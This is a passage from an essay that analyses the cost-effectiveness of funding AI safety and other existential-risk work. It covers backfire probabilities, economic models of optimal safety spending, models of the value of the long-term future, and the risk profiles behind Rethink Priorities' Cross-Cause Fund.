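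Marks accepts a related point about prestige, which is that a recruiter can tell candidates they would indirectly support the company's safety research by joining, even if their job is to make AI more powerful. He thinks people who want to improve the world are very unlikely to do best by accelerating their preferred developer, and he mostly recommends independent evaluators, government institutes and safety teams. A funder can avoid part of this harm by paying for research outside the companies, although some of the people trained through that research will later join them.

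### Misuse

An AI system that reliably does what its operators want is also more useful to operators with bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because nobody can use an AI system to seize power unless it follows their instructions. They also argue that alignment need not have this effect in principle, and recommend good governance and methods for controlling AI systems. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but opposes halting the research because misaligned systems are dangerous too. A project can therefore lower the risk of an AI takeover and still raise total existential risk, and a cost-effectiveness model that counts only takeover risk would record that project as a success.

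McAleese, writing in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, takes a much more favourable view. He calls safety research "robustly positive", meaning it is very likely to help in a wide range of scenarios, and says it is unlikely to backfire. He contrasts it with speeding up AI, which he thinks could easily do harm, but doesn't consider that safety research might itself speed up AI. His view is easier to defend for theoretical work with no commercial use than for the whole field.

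### The break-even condition

None of this evidence yields a probability of harm, but a modeller can work out how much harm a project could do before it stopped being worth funding. Its expected value is zero when the good and bad parts of the formula cancel:

*P(good | effect) × size of good effect = P(bad | effect) × size of bad effect*

Rearranging gives the largest harm the project can bear:

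*size of bad effect ÷ size of good effect = P(good | effect) ÷ P(bad | effect)*

If a project has a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing harm, its expected value is zero when the harm is 2.3 times as large as the benefit. With a 55/45 split, the harm only has to be 1.2 times as large. The other inputs only scale the result, so better estimates of them don't help determine whether the project is worth funding at all.

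The table gives the average result when a project has an effect, as a fraction of the good effect.

| Good/bad split | Break-even size of harm | Harm 0.3 times as large | Harm equally large | Harm twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 9.0 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 70/30 | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 60/40 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 55/45 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| 50/50 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.50 |

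The CCM's alignment presets combine a 70/30 split between helping and doing harm with a harm 0.3 times as large as the benefit, which keeps the expected benefit well above the expected harm. If the harm were as large as the benefit, moving from 70/30 to 55/45 would remove three-quarters of the project's value, and another five percentage points would remove the rest. Nobody can estimate to within five points the chance that alignment research helps. A 55/45 split isn't especially pessimistic, since one of the scenarios Clatterbuck presents uses it, though with harm smaller than the benefit.

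Clatterbuck adds that the chance of backfire matters most for projects that buy few basis points per billion dollars. The break-even condition doesn't depend on how large the effects are, but a project must also do better than the donor's other uses for the money. Suppose an alternative is worth one basis point per billion dollars, and the chance and size of harm are those in the 70/30 row with equal sizes. A project that would buy ten basis points if it could do no harm is still worth four, while one that would buy two is worth 0.8, less than the alternative.

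### A discount or a separate outcome

A model can account for possible harm by discounting the good effect or by drawing harm as a separate outcome, as the CCM does. Both methods give the same average. For example, if an effect has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being equally large but harmful, the average is 0.4 times the good effect.

The two methods give different results for a donor who minds doing harm more than missing a chance to do good. If the donor gives harm twice the weight, the separate outcomes are worth 0.7 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.1, and at three times the weight they are worth −0.2. The discounted version is still worth 0.4 because it includes no harm to weight. Clatterbuck reports that the more speculative projects quickly become net negative for donors who are averse to making no difference or doing harm, or who dislike betting on unknown probabilities. Some donors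 who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes also reject these projects if they are likely enough to backfire.

A discount also doesn't show whether several projects are likely to do harm together. Suppose a donor funds ten projects, each with a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing harm. If their outcomes are independent, there is about a 5% chance that the harmful projects outnumber the good ones. If they all depend on the same idea, and so all do good or all do harm, the chance is 30%. The average is the same in both cases, but spreading the money reduces the risk much less in the second.

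### Harm in the futures that matter most

Discounting the estimate for the chance of harm can mislead even a donor who cares only about the average outcome, because it treats harm as equally likely in every possible future. The CCM does the same, so Rethink Priorities warned that the result could reverse if backfire is linked to fast expansion into space.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are two possible futures. One is modest and has an 80% chance of occurring. The other is vast, has a 20% chance, and is worth 1,000 times as much. In either future, a project will either help or do harm, and the benefit would be as large as the harm. The project has an 80% chance of helping in the modest future but only a 30% chance in the vast one.

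| | Modest future | Vast future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance that the project helps | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Value at stake | 1 | 1,000 | |
| Contribution to expected value | +0.48 | −80 | about −80 |

Overall, the project still has a 70% chance of helping. A model that applied this 70/30 split to both futures would value the project at 0.4 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,000), or about +80. The true figure is about −80, because the project is more likely to do harm than good in the future where the stakes are high.

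In this example, the expected value turns negative once the vast future is worth more than six times the modest one. The CCM's default cut-off keeps the differences in value between futures fairly small, so the problem mainly affects donors who choose a longer horizon. A negative result is also less likely when the possible harm is smaller. If a backfire is only 0.3 times as large as a success, as in the presets, the project does harm on average in the vast future only if its chance of helping there is below about 23%.

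Rethink Priorities didn't claim that such a correlation exists, and it could plausibly run in either direction. If rapid expansion into space depends on fast AI progress, then research that speeds up AI might do the most damage where the most value is at stake. On the other hand, a vast future might be most likely where alignment turns out to be solvable, and research would help most there. If the project had a 90% chance of helping in the vast future and 65% in the modest one, the overall chance would again be 70%, but the expected value would be about +160. Without a reason to favour either direction, independence is a reasonable default, but it is still an assumption about the most valuable futures, which modellers know least about.

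### A theory of past harm

Michael Dickens pointed out that the 2026 estimate of a safety career's value had no term for harm. In response, the student who made the estimate suggested a 90% chance that research cuts AI risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. This would lower the average reduction per doubling from 10% to 8%. Dickens wasn't sure about the numbers and replied that people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why safety work did harm in the past and how they will avoid doing the same. He thought developing that explanation mattered more than adjusting the model's inputs.

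His own theory is that much past research made AI easier to commercialise, and that more theoretical work would have been better. He is less sure that research on current models also crowds out more important long-term work. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, he had already preferred policy work to alignment research, mainly because he doubted the research would succeed in time.

A theory of this kind can be worth more than a more precise average because it helps a funder identify which projects to avoid. Suppose half of all projects have an 80/20 split between good and bad effects and half have a 40/60 split, with equally large good and bad effects (these figures are also invented). The average split is 60/40, so a funder who can't tell the projects apart gets a net 0.2 of a good effect from each project that has any effect. A funder who can identify the better half gets 0.6, three times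 as much. A more precise estimate of the 60/40 average would not help either funder.

The theory also has to be right, and a rule against commercially useful work could make the remaining research less likely to succeed. Marks argues that researchers who skip simple methods such as RLHF can't tell whether a more complicated method adds anything. In the example, the safer projects are still better unless their chance of having any effect is less than a third of the average.

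Holding back research can also hurt the researchers who do it. Jan Kulveit, of a Prague group that studies how AI systems interact, said in the discussion of *What just happened?* that in early 2023 his colleagues had several ideas for making language models more capable, including giving them space to think before answering. They didn't write the ideas up, and carried on with their theoretical work. The group then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, partly, he thought, because almost nobody gets credit for research they decide not to do.

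## What is avoiding a catastrophe assumed to be worth?

A project that does more good than harm can still be a poor use of money, depending on its cost and on the last factor in the formula, the value of avoiding the catastrophe. Modellers assign different values mainly because they count different groups: people alive now, the next few generations, or everyone who might ever live.

### People alive now

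US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. At that value, sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) builds an economic model on this comparison. His baseline gives no weight to future generations. He cites Covid-19 as a precedent, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

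In the model, a single danger arrives at the end of a fixed period, ten years in the baseline. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety. If X is their total safety spending over the period, in years of GDP, the extinction risk is

*risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]*

Here δ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at a half. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%.

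Safety spending is optimal when another dollar of it does people as much good as a dollar of consumption. The benefit of that dollar depends on how much it lowers the risk and on what people's remaining lives are worth. Jones values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of average consumption. Ageing and a 1% yearly discount reduce this to about 120 years by the time the danger arrives. Eliminating all of the removable risk, which is 0.5%, is therefore worth about 0.6 years of GDP.

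With these inputs, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. He also changes the inputs one at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations add twice the value of present lives | 29.5% |

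Jones then draws the inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs, the best amount is zero because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones advises spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

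The percentages look too high even under the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP. Removing the risk completely would be worth 0.6 years of GDP, and this spending removes only about two-thirds of it, so people would pay roughly four times what the reduction is worth to them. This seems to be because the equation compares ten years of safety spending with a single year of lost consumption.

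The table shows solutions to Jones's equation for different levels of effectiveness, first as he wrote it and then counting all ten years of lost consumption. Effectiveness is expressed as the cost of the first basis point, with US GDP taken as $31 trillion.

| Cost of the first basis point | Optimum, Jones's equation | Optimum, all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| $2.8 trillion (ξ = 20%) | 7.2% | 0 |
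| $900 billion (ξ = 50%, the baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| $270 billion (ξ = 90%) | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| $20 billion | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If all ten years are counted, optimal spending in the baseline is zero. But the baseline's assumption about what money can do is extremely pessimistic. It assumes that the first basis point of risk reduction costs about $900 billion, whereas Linch's threshold was $100 million to $1 billion. Some spending is worthwhile as long as the first basis point costs less than about $380 billion, and nearly every estimate in this field is far below that.

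The optimum also falls when spending is very effective, because a smaller sum removes nearly all the removable risk. If the first basis point of risk reduction costs $1 billion, the optimum is a tenth of a percent of GDP. That is still about $30 billion a year, some thirty times what Coefficient Giving's staff expected to move into AI grants in 2026. Jones's broad conclusion that the right amount is far above current spending therefore still holds after the correction if safety work is anywhere near as effective as people in the field believe, but the figure of 8% of GDP does not.

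In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, for an AI that is certain to be safe. They do not model effectiveness. Without the payment, the AI may be misaligned from the start and kill everyone immediately, or it may begin well but be unable to correct its goals and cause extinction 50 years later.

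If the chance of the immediate danger is 10%, the planner gives up 87.5% of consumption. If the chance of each danger is 1%, which Growiec and Prettner match to AI scientist Yann LeCun's low estimates, the planner still gives up at least 10%. With economic growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the planner gives up 25%.

The arithmetic behind these numbers is fairly simple. Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. For an immediate extinction risk p, growth rate g and discount rate ρ, the planner gives up

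*share of consumption = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g ÷ ρ))*

C is today's consumption divided by the level at which life has no value. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, g ÷ ρ is 10, and the published results imply that ln C is about 10.8. Almost half of the value the planner wants to protect therefore comes from expected growth, and the rest depends on setting the level at which life has no value at about one 47,000th of today's consumption. If that level were one hundredth of today's consumption instead, the planner's 25% would fall to 19%, and the lowest figure in the published table would fall from 12% to 6%.

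The assumed attitude to risk has a much larger effect. The planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction to get the boom rather than do without such an AI. Growiec and Prettner think people are more risk-averse than that. When they raise the coefficient of risk aversion from 1 to 1.5, the acceptable chance falls to 0.28%.

They conclude that society vastly underinvests in alignment research, but their model shows only that safety would be worth a great deal if people could buy it outright. A planner who would pay 10% of consumption for perfect safety might still be right to spend very little on research that will probably achieve nothing.

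Donors also can't use the $10 million value of a life the way a government can. At that value, removing one basis point of extinction risk is worth about $340 billion to 340 million Americans, who would otherwise spend the money on their own consumption. A donor might otherwise buy bed nets, which save a life for about $5,000. At that price, removing a basis point of risk for everyone on Earth is worth only the $4 billion calculated earlier.

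By this stricter test, AI safety still does well on optimistic assumptions. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post, uses an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. If the baseline risk is 10% and the spending lasts 30 years, the post puts the cost at $375 per present life saved. A commenter replied that tens of billions of dollars will likely go into reducing existential risk over the next few decades, and that further donations will probably achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. If the $375 applies to that first billion, later donations would save a life for $3,750 to $37,500, and bed nets might well be the better choice.

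### The next few generations

In 2023 Laura Duffy tested what she called the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. It gives equal weight to everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and none to anyone after that, and it assumes population and quality of life stay about the same. Someone in their early twenties today might have grandchildren who are alive in 120 years and great-great-grandchildren who are alive in 180.

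Duffy wrote twelve scenarios for a project costing $100 million. The table gives seven of them.

| Scenario | Any effect | Good, if any effect | Basis points per $1 billion, if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
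| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |

In the same analysis, bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation avert about 19 DALYs per $1,000. Existential-risk work matches nets if it removes about 0.2 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars, or one basis point per $5 billion. At 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, it is about ten times as cost-effective as nets. Clatterbuck's summary still describes nets as roughly comparable to projects that remove less than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, because Duffy treats two causes as competitive whenever they are within a factor of ten. The summary rates projects well above that level as 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as nets.

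Clatterbuck also says that even the most favourable assumptions make existential-risk work only two orders of magnitude more cost-effective than nets. Duffy's own figures are higher, at about 330 to 3,500 times as cost-effective as nets in her three most favourable scenarios. She calls all three implausible because they lie outside the range that even optimistic researchers give.

Some of the more modest scenarios also rest on optimistic assumptions. Scenario 3 assumes that a $100 million project has a 90% chance of changing the level of risk, whereas the CCM assumes 2.7% for its multibillion-dollar alignment project. If the chance in scenario 3 were 2.7% and nothing else changed, the project would avert fewer than 3 DALYs per $1,000, well below bed nets. The CCM's result is higher than this because it assumes that the rare successes have very large effects.

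The comparison with hens depends heavily on their "welfare range", an estimate of how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities' estimates for hens average about 0.29, and at that level cage-free campaigns avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000. That is more than alignment research averts in any scenario except the three implausible ones. If a hen's range is only 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns avert 73, and scenario 4 averts more than twice as many. A donor choosing between hens and alignment research may therefore learn more from studying hens' welfare range than from refining the estimate for alignment.

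### The whole future

Arvo Muñoz Morán, another member of the team at Rethink Priorities, removed the limit on how far ahead to count. In his model, each future year has some value if humanity is still there to enjoy it, and humanity must survive the risk in every year up to then:

*value of the future = sum over all years of (chance of surviving to that year × value of that year)*

A project reduces the risk by a fraction f for a certain number of years, called its persistence. The project's worth is the value of the future with it minus the value without it.

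Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* combines four paths for risk with five for the value of a year. Risk may stay constant, decay exponentially, fall after a time of perils, or fall and then rise again in a second dangerous era (the "two great filters" case). The value of a year may stay constant, grow linearly, grow with the square of time, grow with its cube (as the CCM assumes for space settlement), or follow a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off.

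The table shows the value of a project that cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level for five years. The unit is one year of a world like the one in 2023, or about 6.8 billion years of healthy life.

| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
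| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |

The same small cut in risk is worth about 110 million times as much with a time of perils and cubic growth as with constant risk and constant value. A time of perils alone makes the cut worth 18 times as much, and cubic growth alone makes it worth about 680 times as much, so the total would be about 12,000 if the two effects simply multiplied. The combined factor is much larger because cubic growth adds most of its value very late, and humanity will probably not survive that long unless the risk falls.

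The assumed worth also depends on how long the project's effect lasts. In the most valuable case, it rises from 10,900 to 546,000 years of today's world if the effect lasts 50 years instead of one. Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects last more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and somebody else might have taken the same step a little later.

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the same work, stresses that the worth is finite in all 20 cases. It concludes that a minuscule credence in one case won't overshadow the rest, but this holds only if the credence is extremely small. If a donor gives the time of perils with cubic growth a one-in-a-million chance, and otherwise expects constant risk and value, the project's expected value is still about 110 times its value in the constant case. For anyone who maximises expected value without a time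 limit, the result depends almost entirely on how much credence they give to the few most valuable cases.

### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

In the constant case, Muñoz Morán's figures hardly depend on how high the risk is. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this in *High risk, low reward*, which builds on a simple model by Toby Ord. Suppose that each century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's value plus whatever it can expect from later ones:

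*v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v ÷ r*

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying that by the value of surviving gives the worth of the action:

*f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of the world as it is, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk means that the action removes more danger, but also that humanity won't last as long afterwards. Eliminating this century's risk completely is worth only one more century.

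If the action instead removes a fixed number of basis points of risk, it is worth less when the risk is high. Removing one basis point, d, is worth d × v ÷ r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. That is about 18 days of today's world if the risk is 20% a century, and five years if it is 0.2%. Growth in value widens this gap. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century at a risk of 20%, and about 50,000 times at a risk of 0.2%. So people who expect a high risk in every century can't also claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value.

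Most of them don't expect it in every century. They believe in a time of perils, and Thorstad agrees that this rescues their position if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and that the safe future afterwards is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

*f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S*

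The second term accounts for most of the value. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of what follows. The table shows the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of today's world, assuming that the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
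|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Under constant risk, the same action is worth 0.1 centuries. If the perils last only this century, the formula reduces to f × r × (v + S). A given percentage cut in risk is then *more* valuable when the risk is high, and a one-basis-point cut is worth the same at any current level of risk.

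Carl Sagan and Ord hope that the risk will fall this far because humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds that this explanation lacks detail and tests one part of it, the idea that nations will unite and therefore consider the interests of all humanity. He argues that several countries contain 5% of the world's people, so unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to them, which is much less than the time of perils requires.

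Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason why the risk of catastrophe could fall towards zero. As people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but sees two weaknesses. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry pessimists most, AI and engineered pandemics, come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though each country would rather leave the cost to others. A newer model by Gan, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) partly addresses the first weakness by showing that faster technological development can lower the total risk when standing still is also dangerous.

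Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, out of a total risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine in control of Earth.

The reply most relevant to alignment research is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils by managing every other danger. Thorstad leaves this possibility open in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. Growiec and Prettner caution that an AI that starts with good goals might be unable to correct them as circumstances change, and that people could no longer intervene. Successful alignment would then postpone the danger without removing it, and the period assumed to be safe might still carry considerable risk.

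Thorstad's objections show that a short time of perils is poorly supported, but not that it is extremely unlikely. If a donor assigns a 1% probability to the case with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, that case alone still makes the action worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times its value under constant risk. To reject this high value, the donor has to assign a probability well below 1%, limit how far ahead to count, or refuse to act on small chances of enormous gains.

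### The price each funder can accept

Each way of counting implies a highest acceptable price for a basis point. The table uses Duffy's figures for nets and cage-free campaigns, with Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. It assumes 8 billion people, except in the CCM's thousand-year case, which assumes 10 billion.

| What the funder counts | Life-years per basis point | Price that matches bed nets | Price that matches cage-free campaigns |
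|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, 40 more years each | 32 million | $1.7 billion | $28 million |
| The next 150 years | 120 million | $6.3 billion | $106 million |
| Everyone, with a constant 20% risk per century | 400 million | $21 billion | $350 million |
| Everyone until 3023, as in the CCM | 1 billion | $52 billion | $880 million |
| Everyone, with two centuries at 20% and then 0.1% | 64 billion | $3.4 trillion | $57 billion |

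The price for nets in the first row is lower than the $4 billion above because it is based on years of life, and nets mostly save young children, who have more years left than the average person.

At the CCM's implied price of $625 million per basis point, alignment research is more cost-effective than bed nets in every row. A donor choosing only between those two therefore doesn't need a view about the far future, and would do better to check whether the price is right. If a basis point costs $20 billion, as in Open Philanthropy's pathogen estimate, bed nets are more cost-effective for anyone who counts only the next 150 years.

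The choice is harder for a donor who also considers farmed animals, because it depends on how much a hen's suffering counts and how far into the future the donor looks. At $625 million, alignment research is less cost-effective than cage-free campaigns in the first three rows and more cost-effective in the last two. With the lower welfare ranges, the acceptable prices in the last column are about 15 times as high, and alignment research is less cost-effective only if the donor counts no people except those alive now.

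Funders who want to count the whole future must estimate how likely the risk is to fall soon and stay low, and whether the value of each century will grow. These judgements can change the value of a one-basis-point reduction in risk far more than any plausible finding about a particular research project. A government that answers to present voters can ignore both and use its official value of a life, but it still has to estimate what the money can achieve. In Jones's model, the right budget ranges from nothing to more than 1% of GDP depending on that estimate.

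## What happens when such a model has to divide real money?

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026), the organisation behind the CCM, launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides pooled donations among global health, animal welfare and the reduction of catastrophic risks. It sets the percentages with a new model, the CCF model, and has had to settle all of these judgements at once to do so. A research tool can show several scenarios and leave the choice to the reader, but a fund has to allocate every dollar. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives this as the reason for publishing one exact split, and acknowledges that many nearby splits are probably just as defensible.

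The CCF model compares eight existing funds and doesn't evaluate alignment research by itself. Two of the funds work on global health, three on animal welfare, one on nuclear weapons policy, one (Sentinel Bio) on biosecurity, and one on AI. The AI fund is the Frontier AI Fund of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* says only that this fund supports "key opportunities in AI safety", but its examples of what the model can compare include a grant for AI policy and lobbying for AI regulation. The AI fund's score is therefore an average over a mixed portfolio.

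### How a fund gets its score

For each fund, Rethink Priorities simulates thousands to millions of possible results and estimates what another $1 million would achieve. At launch, each fund had a separate estimate for every combination of six time periods and eight risk profiles. The first period is the next five years, and the last is everything more than 500 years away. A risk profile is a rule for reducing the simulated results to one number.

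The donor's own assumptions come in afterwards, as a "worldview". This is a package of moral weights (how much a year of a hen's suffering counts against a year of human life, for instance), a discount factor for each period, and one risk profile. For each kind of effect that a fund has,

*score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (effect in the period × discount factor for the period)*

A fund's total score is the sum of the scores for its effects. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows the calculation with data from 31 March 2026. Its first worldview counts only humans, is risk-neutral, and uses discount factors that fall from 1 for the next five years to 0.1 after year 500. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 life-years in the first period, 1,300 in the next three, and none after that. After discounting, these total about 12,900, and reduced disability and higher incomes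 raise the fund's total score to 20,024.

The biosecurity fund scores 1.12 × 10³¹, nearly all of it from the last period, when its modeled value is around 10³² life-years. For the fund to reach that total, the future has to contain about 10³⁸ years of human life if $1 million lowers existential risk by a hundredth of a basis point (an invented figure that matches Linch's $100 million per basis point). The CCM's thousand-year default implies about 10¹³ years of human life.

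With stakes this large, the biosecurity fund would still beat GiveWell's if it were a billion billion times less effective than the model assumes. Under this worldview, a better estimate of how much risk a fund removes can change its rank among the catastrophic-risk funds, but not whether it beats global health, unless the new estimate shows that the fund adds risk.

When comparing the biosecurity fund with GiveWell's, almost all that matters about the last discount factor is whether it is zero. A user would have to lower it from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ to bring the two funds level. At the launch, one commenter asked whether results would depend heavily on entering zero or anything else for the period after year 500. Rethink Priorities confirmed that they could, and said that it limits the problem by combining several worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight.

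Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* doesn't state how much risk the model assumes the AI fund removes, or how likely it assumes the fund is to backfire. For such inputs, it refers readers to a separate document on each fund's cost-effectiveness. The published scores show how the fund's possible gains compare with its possible losses, but interpreting them requires a closer look at the risk profiles.

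### The risk profiles

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines five rules, one of which comes in several strengths. The neutral profile takes the plain average, and the downside-critical profile multiplies every loss by five before averaging. The upside-sceptical profile ranks the simulated results from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, a result at percentile *p* gets

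*weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))*

The weight is 22% at the 98th percentile and 1% at the 99th, and the model sets it to zero from the 99.9th up. The model then divides by the average weight, about 0.98. A combined profile applies both the discount on gains and the fivefold weight on losses.

The fifth rule, weighted linear utility, comes from a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson. It gives less weight to larger gains and more weight to larger losses, by the same amount for a given size. If a gain has a weight of 0.8, a loss of the same size has a weight of 1.2.

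The CCM's alignment megaproject shows how much the choice of rule matters. It has a 1.9% chance of success and a 0.8% chance of backfiring, with harm 30% as large as the benefit of success. If a success is worth 100, the project scores as follows:

| Risk profile | Treatment of results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Plain average | 1.66 |
| Downside-critical | Losses count five times | 0.70 |
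| Upside-sceptical | Best 2.5% of results mostly drop out | −0.19 |
| Combined | Both adjustments | −1.2 |

All of the project's successes lie in the top 1.9% of results, so the upside-sceptical profile cuts them to less than 3% of their value. It counts backfires in full because they are at the other end of the ranking. The project therefore scores below zero, even though backfires are rarer and smaller than successes in the CCM.

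If the project instead has a 19% chance of a success worth 10, its neutral score is still 1.66, but most of its successes now fall below the 97.5th percentile, and its upside-sceptical score is about 1.5. Under this profile, a project can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on whether it is given a small chance of a large effect or a larger chance of a smaller one.

Rethink Priorities calls the 2.5% threshold a judgement call and says that a different one would have changed the results. The choice to discount only one end of the distribution is at least as important. In the launch discussion, Michael St Jules described a kind of risk aversion that discounts both extreme gains and extreme losses. He was discussing effects on insects and other small animals, but the same rule would remove most of the backfires in the example along with most of the successes.

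### Why the AI fund's score changes sign

The table gives the March scores of the three catastrophic-risk funds, in units of 10³⁰. The third column of figures shows the value of the gains that the upside-sceptical profile removes, calculated from the two published scores and the average weight of 0.98.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside-sceptical | Gains removed | Gains removed ÷ neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
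| Biosecurity | 11.2 | −0.518 | 11.7 | 1.05 |
| Nuclear weapons | 11.1 | −0.521 | 11.6 | 1.05 |
| AI | 1.10 | −27.1 | 27.6 | 25 |

The AI fund has the lowest neutral score of the three but the largest possible gains, more than twice those of the biosecurity fund. Its possible losses nearly cancel those gains. Without the best results, the fund's score averages about −26.5. Adding back the discounted gains of 27.6 gives the neutral score of 1.1, so those gains are about 25 times the fund's net score.

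A small difference between two large quantities is very sensitive to errors in either. If the AI fund's largest gains were 4% smaller, its neutral score would be zero. If they were 37% larger, its score would match the biosecurity fund's. The biosecurity fund's gains would have to shrink by about 96% for its score to reach zero. Nobody can estimate the benefits of AI safety grants to within 4%, so the positive sign of the AI fund's neutral score carries very little information.

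The simulation itself could produce an error of that size. If, for example, the gains came from only 100 of the simulated runs and each gain were equally large, chance alone would typically move their total by about 10%. This is a milder form of the instability that made the CCM's long-run averages change sign.

The scores also imply much more harm than the earlier model did. Expected harm cancels about 13% of the expected benefit in the CCM's alignment presets, but at least 96% for the AI fund in the March data. This may be partly because the CCM's presets describe research projects, while the AI fund also pays for policy work. But Rethink Priorities appears to have become far less confident that money for AI safety does good on balance, and this affects the AI fund's score more than the size of the future does.

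Rethink Priorities' explanation of the negative scores, that the model treats "the most likely outcome as slightly harmful", is misleading. In the megaproject example, the upside-sceptical score is negative even though the most likely outcome by far, at 97.3%, is no effect at all. The score is negative because the average falls below zero once most of the value of the best 2.5% of results is removed. A donor could accept this and still think that a typical grant does nothing, or even a little good.

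The negative score is also weak evidence about alignment research in particular. If policy work caused most of the possible losses and research most of the possible gains, a fund that supported only research could have a clearly positive score under the neutral profile. The published numbers are equally compatible with the opposite split.

### Worldviews that ignore the far future

At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund's split drew on 14 worldviews. Five of them, with a combined credence (degree of belief) of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Estimates of dollars per basis point matter most for these five. Averting one basis point of extinction risk saves at most about 80 million life-years over the next century. For a risk-neutral donor, the AI fund could therefore match GiveWell's score of about 20,000 per $1 million only if averting a basis point cost no more than about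 $4 billion.

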